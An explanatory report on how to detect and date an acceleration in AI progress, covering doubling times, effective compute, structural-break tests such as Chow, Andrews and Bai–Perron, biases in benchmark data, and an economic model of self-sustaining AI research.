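# Detecting acceleration in AI research output and algorithmic progress

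## What counts as an acceleration in AI progress

AI systems have improved quickly and fairly regularly for more than a decade. Researchers track the pace with test scores, computing budgets and counts of research output. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of improvement, rather than one good year or one unusually strong model. Interest in detecting one has grown because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so better AI could speed up the research that improves AI further.

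In autumn 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.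 Someone therefore has to judge whether an apparent doubling of pace is real, whether it will last, and whether AI caused it.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth rate is the increase in a quantity over some period, relative to its size at the start. If the growth rate stays constant, the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, which is exponential growth. The doubling time, meaning the time the quantity takes to double, is then constant too. For a doubling time of D months, the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 12/D:

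- 7 months gives 3.3 times a year
- 4 months gives 8 times a year
- 89 days gives about 17 times a year

Converting doubling times to yearly growth factors matters because a small-looking change in doubling time can mean a large change in yearly growth. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 89 days, a factor of 2.4, raises the yearly growth factor fivefold.

"Twice as fast" is ambiguous because it can refer to the number of doublings per year or to the yearly growth factor. *METR Time Horizons* compares a 7-month doubling time with a newer estimate of about 3.5 months. The yearly growth factor rises from 3.3 to about 10, which is three times as large, but the post describes the change as twice as fast "in log space". That convention is sensible, since halving the doubling time doubles the number of doublings per year and squares the yearly growth factor.

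On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and an acceleration as a line that gets steeper. One measure that grows this way is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. On an ordinary chart, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is nine hours tall and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is too small to see, but on a logarithmic chart the earlier step is taller because it is three doublings and the later one is two. The raw hours seem to show a recent explosion mostly because any exponential curve looks steepest near its end.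 Some capability scores don't need a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, rises by roughly the same number of points each year when progress is steady.

Analysts usually estimate a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the natural logarithm of the quantity and dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the slope. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this method to estimate that the training compute of frontier models (the amount of calculation used to train them) doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months. It estimates that the number of parameters in those models doubled every 8.9 months, with a much wider interval of 7.2 to 11.6 months. Fitting a single line assumes that the growth rate was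 constant over the fourteen years, so a narrow interval around the slope is not evidence that the rate never changed.

### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

The table gives six readings, one per period, of an invented quantity that doubles each period at first.

| Pattern | Readings | Growth factor in each period | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | One straight line |
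| Level jump | 1, 2, 4, 16, 32, 64 | 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 | A step up, then a line parallel to the old one |
| Single change of slope | 1, 2, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | A line that bends once |
| Slope that keeps rising | 1, 2, 4, 16, 128, 2,048 | 2, 2, 4, 8, 16 | A curve that steepens without end |

A level jump is a one-time gain after which growth continues at the old rate. It is not an acceleration, even though growth during the jump looks exactly like one. The single change of slope is an acceleration, and the date of the bend is the trend break. The slope ratio is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it. Here it is 2, since the quantity goes from one doubling per period to two. A slope that keeps rising is the expected result of a self-sustaining acceleration, or takeoff, in which better AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive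 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines such an acceleration as capabilities progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

All the series except steady growth have the same values up to the fourth reading. At that point, even perfect measurements cannot distinguish a jump from a bend or the start of a takeoff. Only later readings can, and noise in real readings makes this harder.

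Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, looked like about six months of progress in two on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd gave four possible explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a weak spell. Anthropic could have made an unusually large one-time increase in training compute, which brings future gains forward but cannot continue at that rate. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the fast pace should continue. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. Todd favoured the fluke and the compute increase. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic crediting human research rather than AI assistance, and adds that larger training compute was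 likely another factor. One model was not enough to determine whether progress had accelerated, but METR's estimate covers a full year of Anthropic's progress, up to October 2026, which is much harder to attribute to a single lucky model.

An industry's growth rate can keep rising even if no company's growth rate does. In the same essay, Todd added up the revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, and found growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, so the total moved toward Anthropic's rate as Anthropic's share of it grew. Any industry-wide measure can have this problem, because the sum of two steady exponentials with different rates always steepens on a logarithmic chart until the faster one dominates.

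More frequent releases can also mechanically look like faster progress, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out. Analysts often keep only record models, those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. As one check on the effect of release timing, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records and analysed the daily values along them.

### Inputs, output, efficiency and capability

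"Progress" can refer to several quantities, which need not speed up together. Cunningham and colleagues describe how these quantities are linked, with human labour and existing AI producing better algorithms, which combine with training compute to produce more capable models.

The main inputs to AI progress are people and computing power. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that total staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year over 2023–2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Rapid growth in inputs is therefore normal, and only a change in that growth could explain a change in the pace of progress. The published figures also leave a lot out. One estimate is that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found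 no data on the compute that developers use to run AI systems as researchers. Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation, since a company whose AI does more of the research may need fewer researchers.

Research output means papers, discoveries and code, which are often easy to count but hard to value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that growth sped up in 2025 and again in 2026. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, adds that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good as the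 old, Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone produce a researcher uplift (the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective work) of more than 2. That estimate is well below 8, and it depends on assumptions that others at METR dispute.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If the same benchmark score takes half as much compute as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues found that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling of efficiency every nine months. Other methods give quite different rates. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year across all of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and argues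 that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense.

Capability, meaning what the finished models can do, is what most people care about, but it comprises several quantities. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, which allows models five attempts at a machine-learning task and no outside tools, showed none, although its record before the suspected change was short. An acceleration in capability may therefore be limited to the skills that developers find easiest to train.

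### Effective compute, and what chips alone can do

Effective compute combines two of these quantities into one number:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Effective compute measures how much raw compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with the old methods. It is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses training compute growth of about 4.5 times a year and efficiency growth of about 3 times a year for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so effective compute grows about 13.5 times a year.

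Suppose that efficiency keeps growing at 3 times a year, while a spending boom doubles the growth rate of training compute on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5 to about 20 times a year. Effective compute then grows about 61 times a year, which is nearly 1.6 times the old pace on the same scale, even though nobody has found new ideas any faster. A one-time increase in spending can have a similar effect on a single model. If effective compute normally grows 13.5 times a year, an extra fivefold increase in training compute equals a little over seven months of ordinary progress. Todd guessed from Mythos Preview's price that the model was about five times larger than its predecessor. Compute could therefore explain the jump, though this arithmetic doesn't show that it does.

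Older data show the link between compute and test scores. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that above a certain size, models gained about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for every tenfold increase in training compute.

The same calculation can be reversed to find how much efficiency must speed up to produce a given acceleration in capability. If capability doubles its pace while training compute grows as before, efficiency must more than double its own pace, because it has to make up the whole difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. The growth figures above give about 3.4 times, or about 2.7 if efficiency starts out growing tenfold a year.

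The two factors may not be independent, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 calculations of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, although the algorithms were the same in both comparisons. A developer that buys chips faster may therefore see its measured algorithmic efficiency improve faster too, so a gain attributed to software is weaker evidence about research progress than it seems.

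Forecasters have trouble with the concept even after careful preparation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a "3X acceleration of progress" through the growth of effective compute, but still found signs that participants interpreted it differently. The term is easy to misread because tripling the pace of 13.5-fold annual growth on a logarithmic scale means growth of almost 2,500-fold a year, where a casual reader might expect 40-fold.

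### Did the pace change, when, and why

Showing an acceleration requires answering these three questions, and the answers depend on each other. METR's estimate of how much the pace changed at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 times, which would hardly count as a change, to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

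The date an acceleration began limits its possible causes, because an AI tool cannot have caused a speed-up that began before researchers had it. The causes can also change over time. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the faster pace was new. Estimating these shares requires evidence about inputs and how the research is done, not just a capability curve, since chips, new hires or AI doing research could all produce the same bend. Cotra reports that METR's reasons for the attribution are among the redacted passages.

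## Statistical tests for a change of trend and their errors

To decide whether the pace changed, analysts fit the same series, on a logarithmic scale or a capability index, first with one straight line and then with a line whose slope changes at some date. The second fit is always at least as good because the extra slope can follow some of the noise, so a better fit alone does not prove that the trend changed. A statistical test measures whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would usually produce. Economists developed most of these tests for series with decades of monthly or quarterly readings, whereas a series of leading AI models may have a dozen readings at irregular dates.

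### A date chosen in advance

Suppose an analyst suspects, before looking at any scores, that a new coding tool sped up research, and knows when researchers got it. The Chow test, which dates from 1960, suits this case. The analyst fits one line to all n readings and adds up the squared residuals, a residual being the distance between a reading and the line. Call that sum SSR(all). The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date, which gives SSR(before) and SSR(after). The test statistic, as Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, sets it out, is

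F = [(SSR(all) − SSR(before) − SSR(after)) / k] / [(SSR(before) + SSR(after)) / (n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 for a line with a starting level and a slope. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining noise. If nothing changed, F is usually around 1. The analyst rejects the single line if F exceeds a threshold that it would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

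A jump in level raises the F statistic just as a change in slope does, so a large F doesn't establish an acceleration. To test for an acceleration alone, the analyst divides the difference between the two slopes by its standard error, the typical size of the error in that difference. Neither test gives a confidence interval for the date of the change, because the analyst assumes that date.

Assuming the wrong date for a change weakens the test. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the coefficient linking two variables tripled halfway through. The F statistic was 374 at the true date, but 11 when the assumed date was a quarter of the way through and 18 when it was three quarters. The change was so large that even the wrong dates gave significant results, but with a wrong date the test could miss a smaller change.

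Another form of the test works when there are too few later readings to fit a second line. The analyst fits a trend to the earlier readings, extrapolates it, and tests whether later readings miss the forecast by more than expected. A single new AI model is enough to run the test, but the earlier sample must end before the change. In the same simulation, the test statistic was 9.1 when the baseline ended at the break, 2.1 when it ran 50 readings past the break, and 1.5 when it ran 75 past. Including the first fast months of AI progress in the "normal" trend weakens the test in the same way.

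### How long a doubled pace takes to show

The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ is the typical size of the noise, t is each reading's date and t̄ is the average date. The slope becomes more precise with less noise, more readings or a wider spread of dates.

A hypothetical capability index rises 13.6 points a year, with noise of 2 points per model. With eight models spaced evenly over 18 months, the estimated slope has a standard error of 1.4 points a year. The slope then doubles to 27.2 points a year on a date the analyst knows in advance.

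| Time since the break | Models since the break | Standard error of the new slope | Standard error of the difference | Standard errors between the slopes | Chance of detection at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 69% |
| 8 months | 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 12 months | 6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 | over 99% |

At the usual 5% threshold (1.96 standard errors), the test would miss a real doubling of the pace about two times in three after four months, but almost never after a year. A non-significant result in the first few months is therefore very weak evidence that the pace is unchanged.

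Forcing the two lines to meet at the break helps a little, because the earlier models then determine more precisely where the new line starts. After four months, the doubled slope differs from the original by 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. However, joined lines cannot represent a jump in level, so a jump will appear partly as a change of slope.

### What happens when the data choose the date

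Analysts usually notice a bend first and then test for it. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed a more honest procedure, which is to calculate F at every candidate date m and take the largest value:

sup F = max F(m), for m between m₀ and m₁

The limits m₀ and m₁ exclude dates near either end of the sample, where one of the lines would have too few readings. A common choice is to exclude the first and last 15%.

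When an analyst tests many possible break dates and keeps the largest F value, that value tends to be high even if the trend never changed, because the search picks the date at which the noise looks most like a break. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so a search over ten dates has a lower false-alarm rate than that, but still well above 5%. In large samples, the rate is roughly a third if the analyst tests for a change in one coefficient, excludes the first and last 15% of the sample as break dates, and keeps the ordinary threshold for a single date.

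*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) works out how large the maximum gets by chance. Ordinary theory fails because the break date is a parameter only if there is a break. The table shows 5% thresholds for k × F, using the recalculated values from Andrews's 2003 correction to that article.

| Coefficients that may change | Known date | Search over the middle 70% of the sample | Search over the middle 90% |
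|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

For a single coefficient, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.9. This reduces the chance of detecting the doubled slope after four months from 35% to roughly 9%, and the analyst needs about eight months of data rather than six for a reasonable chance of detecting it. These figures are only a guide, because the thresholds assume explanatory variables without a trend, and the explanatory variable in an AI series is time, which has one.

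A search for a break also returns a date even if there was no break. In a simulated series with no change, Zivot found the largest F statistic at reading 142 of 200, though its value of 2.9 was not significant. In another series, where the coefficient drifted at random throughout, the largest F was 113, at reading 77. That is overwhelming evidence that the coefficient was not constant, but nothing special happened at reading 77. If AI progress sped up gradually, the same test could find a highly significant trend break on a date when nothing in particular occurred.

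### Resampling a series that has no break

Analysts can avoid standard thresholds by measuring how often their own procedure raises a false alarm:

1. Fit one straight line to the real data and note the size of the residuals.
2. Generate an artificial series with the same line and the same release dates, but fresh random noise.
3. Search the artificial series for a break exactly as in the real data, and record the largest F.
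4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

Every artificial series goes through the same search, so the comparison accounts for the search. Unlike the published thresholds, it also accounts for the small sample and the trend in time.

The p-value for a break can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012) searches for a break in a forecasting equation for US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and gets a maximum statistic of 27. If the break date had been known in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.0003. Andrews's method, which accounts for the search over dates, gives 0.008, which still looks convincing. Resampling raises the p-value to 0.106, meaning that more than one in ten series with no break would produce a statistic at least as large.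 Andrews's tables were badly wrong even for an equation with seven coefficients and about 200 readings. AI series have far fewer readings, so resampling should be the default for them.

Hansen's version draws each artificial value independently, so it assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. If neighbouring models have similar errors, the artificial series must reproduce that similarity.

### How precisely the data can date a break

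The usual estimate of a break date is the date that gives the smallest total of squared residuals, which is also the date with the largest F. Its precision depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. For a shift of size δ in the average level of a series, the standard 95% interval, due to Jushan Bai, is

estimated date ± 11.0 × (σ/δ)² readings

Detecting a shift twice as large as the noise takes about 3 readings on each side of the change, and detecting a shift equal to the noise takes 11. An AI series may not have 22 readings in total.

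Dating a change of slope needs a different calculation. If the two lines meet at the break, the estimated date is where they cross. Its standard error is roughly the standard error of the vertical gap between the lines at that point, divided by the change in slope. In the invented index, a year after the doubling, the standard error of the date is 1.7 months, which gives a 95% interval of about three and a half months either way. By then the acceleration is beyond reasonable doubt, but it could have started at any time in a seven-month window. Developers often release several models and tools in seven months, so the date alone would rarely identify a cause.

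Both calculations can understate the uncertainty. According to Casini and Perron's review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), Bai's intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small, and the approximation behind them is poor for a change in a linear trend. Elliott and Müller proposed testing each possible date and keeping those that the test doesn't reject. Their intervals have the most accurate coverage, but can span the whole sample even when the break is large. Eo and Morley (2015) instead use a likelihood ratio to keep every date that fits nearly as well as the best one. Their intervals tend to be too wide.

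Methods for dating a break can disagree widely. For the US growth equation, Hansen estimated a break at the end of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from spring 1979 to spring 1982, while the Elliott–Müller interval ran from spring 1981 to spring 2011 and didn't contain the estimate. Hansen recommends calculating both intervals. When they differ this much, the sensible reading is that the data barely identify a date, if there was a break at all.

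### More than one break

Progress may have changed pace several times, and a test for one break can miss a burst after which the old pace returns. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to any number of breaks. For a given number, their method picks the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Trying every combination would take too long with three or more breaks, but a series of T readings contains at most T(T + 1)/2 segments. Bai and Perron (2003) describe an algorithm that calculates the fit of each segment once and then assembles the best combination.

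To choose the number of breaks, the analyst starts with ℓ breaks, searches each segment for one more, and calculates

F(ℓ + 1 | ℓ) = [SSR with ℓ breaks − smallest SSR with one more] / σ²

If the statistic exceeds its threshold, the analyst keeps the extra break and searches for another. The threshold rises with ℓ because there are more segments in which chance could produce a break. Each break date has its own confidence interval, calculated from the readings on either side, as for a single break.

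Casini and Perron warn against following this sequence mechanically, because it sometimes stops too early. They recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against that of any number up to a maximum. They also note that in many models, fitting one break to a series with two will find one of the true dates, given enough data. This is not guaranteed when the breaks are in a linear trend, so the single date from a simple search of an AI trend could match neither break.

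Segmented regression, which epidemiologists call joinpoint regression, is a closely related method in which the lines must meet:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + δ₁(t − ψ₁)₊ + δ₂(t − ψ₂)₊ + … + noise

The subscript plus sign means that a term is zero before its break date ψ, so each δ is the change of slope at that date. To choose the number of breaks, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. In *Quantifying ASF Outbreak Dynamics in the Philippines (2019–2023) Using Joinpoint Regression*, a study of African swine fever, the formula is

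BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln(n)

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and p the number of parameters. The study compared models with zero to five breaks and kept the one with the lowest score.

Each break adds two parameters, a date and a change of slope, so BIC favors adding one only if it reduces n ln(RSS/n) by more than 2 ln(n). This means the break has to remove about 31% of the residual sum of squares (RSS) with 14 models, but only about 9% with 100. BIC has no fixed false-alarm rate, and a search over dates in a short series can remove 31% by luck more often than the formula might suggest. The alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the residuals to make artificial series without the extra break. *A Join Point Survival Model for Brain Tumor Patients* treats BIC as a strong competitor mainly because permutation tests take so much computing, which is hardly a concern with a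 few dozen AI models.

To estimate the error in a break date, analysts can use the crossing-point formula or, better, refit the model to many resampled series and take the spread of the estimated dates. The shorter the series, the fewer breaks are worth considering. *Trends and impact of government prevention policies on pulmonary tuberculosis notification*, a study of tuberculosis in Ningbo, allowed at most one break for 7 to 11 data points, two for 12 to 16, and three for 17 or more. By that rule, most series of record models could support one or two breaks.

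### Monitoring as new models arrive

An analyst who reruns a test after every release is searching again, this time over occasions to raise the alarm. Sequential methods set their thresholds with this in mind. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Before each new reading, the analyst forecasts it from a line through all earlier readings. The forecast error, divided by its expected size, is

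w(t) = [y(t) − forecast(t)] / √f(t)

where f(t) is larger when the forecast rests on few readings or reaches far ahead. The running total is

CUSUM(t) = [w(k + 1) + … + w(t)] / σ(w)

where σ(w) is the standard deviation of the errors. While the trend holds, errors of opposite sign mostly cancel. After an acceleration, model after model lands above its forecast and the total climbs. The alarm sounds when it leaves the band

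±0.948 × [√(n − k) + 2(t − k)/√(n − k)]

which a steady series leaves about 5% of the time over a planned run of n readings. Open-ended monitoring needs a wider band.

CUSUM gives no confidence interval for the break date. The cumulative sum crosses the band some time after the change, so the analyst has to estimate the date separately by least squares. The test is also rather insensitive to a change of trend. Zivot describes it as essentially a test for a change in level and notes that other tests have more power. Each refitted line also absorbs some of the new slope, so later forecasts partly catch up with the faster trend.

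With 15% trimming and four years of data, searches over past dates exclude any break in the last seven months, the period people most want to know about. Hansen describes a test that Andrews designed for this problem. It measures how badly the last few readings fit and compares the result with every earlier run of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier runs that fit at least as badly. The invented index has only eight old models, which is too few for any choice of test to fix. They contain six runs of three, so the p-value can change only in steps of one sixth.

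### A simulated acceleration in benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how soon they could detect an acceleration in the kind of data behind the ECI. They simulated models whose true capability rose linearly and then sped up, for example at the start of 2027, while new benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. The detection procedure used only these scores to estimate each model's capability. It then fitted two lines to the leading models, with the break date free, and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

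With a moderate amount of noise, the procedure detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. That is much faster than in the invented index above, mainly because the simulation has sixty models a year, ten times as many as the index. The example noise is also lower, at about one month of normal progress instead of nearly two. With 15 such models in three months, the slope formula puts a doubled slope about three standard errors above the original slope. Real data are probably scarcer, since only a few of each year's models are at the frontier and several may come from the same family.

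Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The slope formula predicts nearly the same increase. If models arrive at a constant rate, the slope's standard error is inversely proportional to elapsed time to the power 1.5, so eight times the noise requires 8 to the power 2/3, or 4, times as long. Better measurement would therefore shorten the wait considerably.

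The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time, which surprised Ho and colleagues. By the slope formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one. A likely explanation is that the alarm rule uses the slope ratio without accounting for its standard error. Soon after any candidate date, the second slope is estimated from so few models that its ratio to the first can be large by chance.

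The same weakness would explain the false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the procedure still flagged one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that the pace of progress had just doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. Applied to real scores, the method gave a slope ratio of 1.95 in 2024, just under its threshold of 2.

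The simulation also tested the procedure on an easy case, a sharp bend of exactly the shape it fits. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous and would then need other methods.

### Problems particular to AI data

Samples of record models violate the assumption that noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model that scores too high by luck becomes a record, and an unlucky one drops out of the sample. The size of this bias depends on how many models compete. The best of three similar models exceeds their average by about 0.85 times the noise, and the best of six by about 1.27 times. If developers double their releases from three to six, the record in the invented index therefore rises by about 0.8 points even if the underlying models don't improve. This gain occurs only once, but normal progress over four months is only 4.5 points, so in a short window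 the gain looks like a faster slope. Resampling can correct for this bias if the analyst simulates all models, including those that never set a record, and then keeps only the records in each simulated series.

Models released close together give good evidence about the level of capability at that time but almost none about its rate of change, even when the number of models looks adequate. Developers often launch competing models within weeks of each other, or one model in several sizes. If the three models after the break in the invented index came out within one month instead of over four months, the standard error of the new slope would rise from 8.5 to 34 points a year, which is more than the doubled slope itself.

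Errors in AI scores are probably correlated as well. Successive models from one developer share training data and methods, so a benchmark that happens to favour them will overstate several scores in a row. In a long series, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors makes the true standard error of a slope about 1.7 times what the simple formula gives. For the invented index after a year, that would reduce the result from 4.9 standard errors to about 2.8, which is no longer enough to show a change in trend if the analyst has searched for the date.

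Corrections for correlation exist, but they need long series to work well. Casini and Perron report that tests can still raise too many false alarms when errors are strongly correlated. Some corrected tests also become less able to detect a break as it grows past a certain size. In the worst case the errors accumulate, so that each model's error includes the whole deviation of the one before, and the series can drift from its trend for years without any change in the underlying pace. Analysts would then study the changes between readings rather than the readings. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, consider how to date a break when the kind of error is unknown, as it usually is with AI data.

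Revisions to an index can move a break after analysts have reported it. An index such as the ECI estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so new results can change old scores. The latest scores are the most likely to change. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A break that depends on the last two or three models therefore needs checking against later versions of the index. It also helps to keep the original scores from each date, because a test on revised data can't show what an analyst would have concluded at the time.

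### Dating the eras of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 6 months afterwards. Resampling gave 95% intervals of 17 to 29 months for the earlier period and 4 to 9 months for the later one. The wide gap between these intervals is strong evidence that growth accelerated.

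Sevilla and colleagues saw no clear discontinuity around 2010 and chose that year as the start of the new era partly from the history of the field, such as the spread of training on graphics chips. Starting the era in 2012 instead made almost no difference to the slopes. This supports the finding of acceleration, but it also means the slopes can't be used to determine the date. The intervals around the doubling times assume fixed dates, so they leave out this uncertainty.

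The third era that Sevilla and colleagues identify is less well supported. From late 2015, a group of very large models used about 100 times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled every 10 months. This is a level jump, possibly followed by slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye and then chose a numerical cutoff to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

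Analysts using shorter periods had reached conflicting conclusions. Amodei and Hernandez found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, based on 15 systems. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020 and argued that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the conflict to small samples and to fitting one trend where there were two. Among record models, two systems were enough to make a steady trend look like a slowdown. The compute of record models after 2015 doubled about once a year when the sample included two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and about as fast as before when it excluded them.

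## How a self-sustaining acceleration would look in the data

Trend tests can establish that AI progress sped up. Judging whether the speed-up will feed on itself takes a model of how research effort turns into better technology. The standard one comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research effort, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

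The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. If β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers could make only once.

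If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. A field can avoid this slowdown by adding researchers. If effort grows at a constant rate, efficiency settles into exponential growth at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Steady growth in effort is enough to produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, without any feedback from AI.

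### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ/β exceeds 1. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, it takes 1.78 times as much effort to keep growth at the same rate after efficiency doubles. The doubling also doubles the available effort, so growth speeds up. With λ = 0.4, it takes 2.38 times as much effort, so growth slows down.

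| Doublings completed | Length of the next doubling, λ = 0.6 | Length of the next doubling, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

These two paths lead to opposite outcomes but look similar for years. If the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months on both, the accelerating path completes its fourth doubling after about 32 months, when the slowing path has completed 3.3. Efficiency on the accelerating path is then only 1.6 times that on the slowing path, and published estimates of a single year's efficiency gain differ by a larger factor. The accelerating path's growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold gain that takes five and a half years.

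That path reaches infinite efficiency after about 11 years, so some assumption must fail before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, identifies one candidate in the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, a demanding condition because training and testing a new model takes time. The paper also describes growth that stays faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. In the data, the doubling time would then keep falling, but less sharply than the simple equation predicts.

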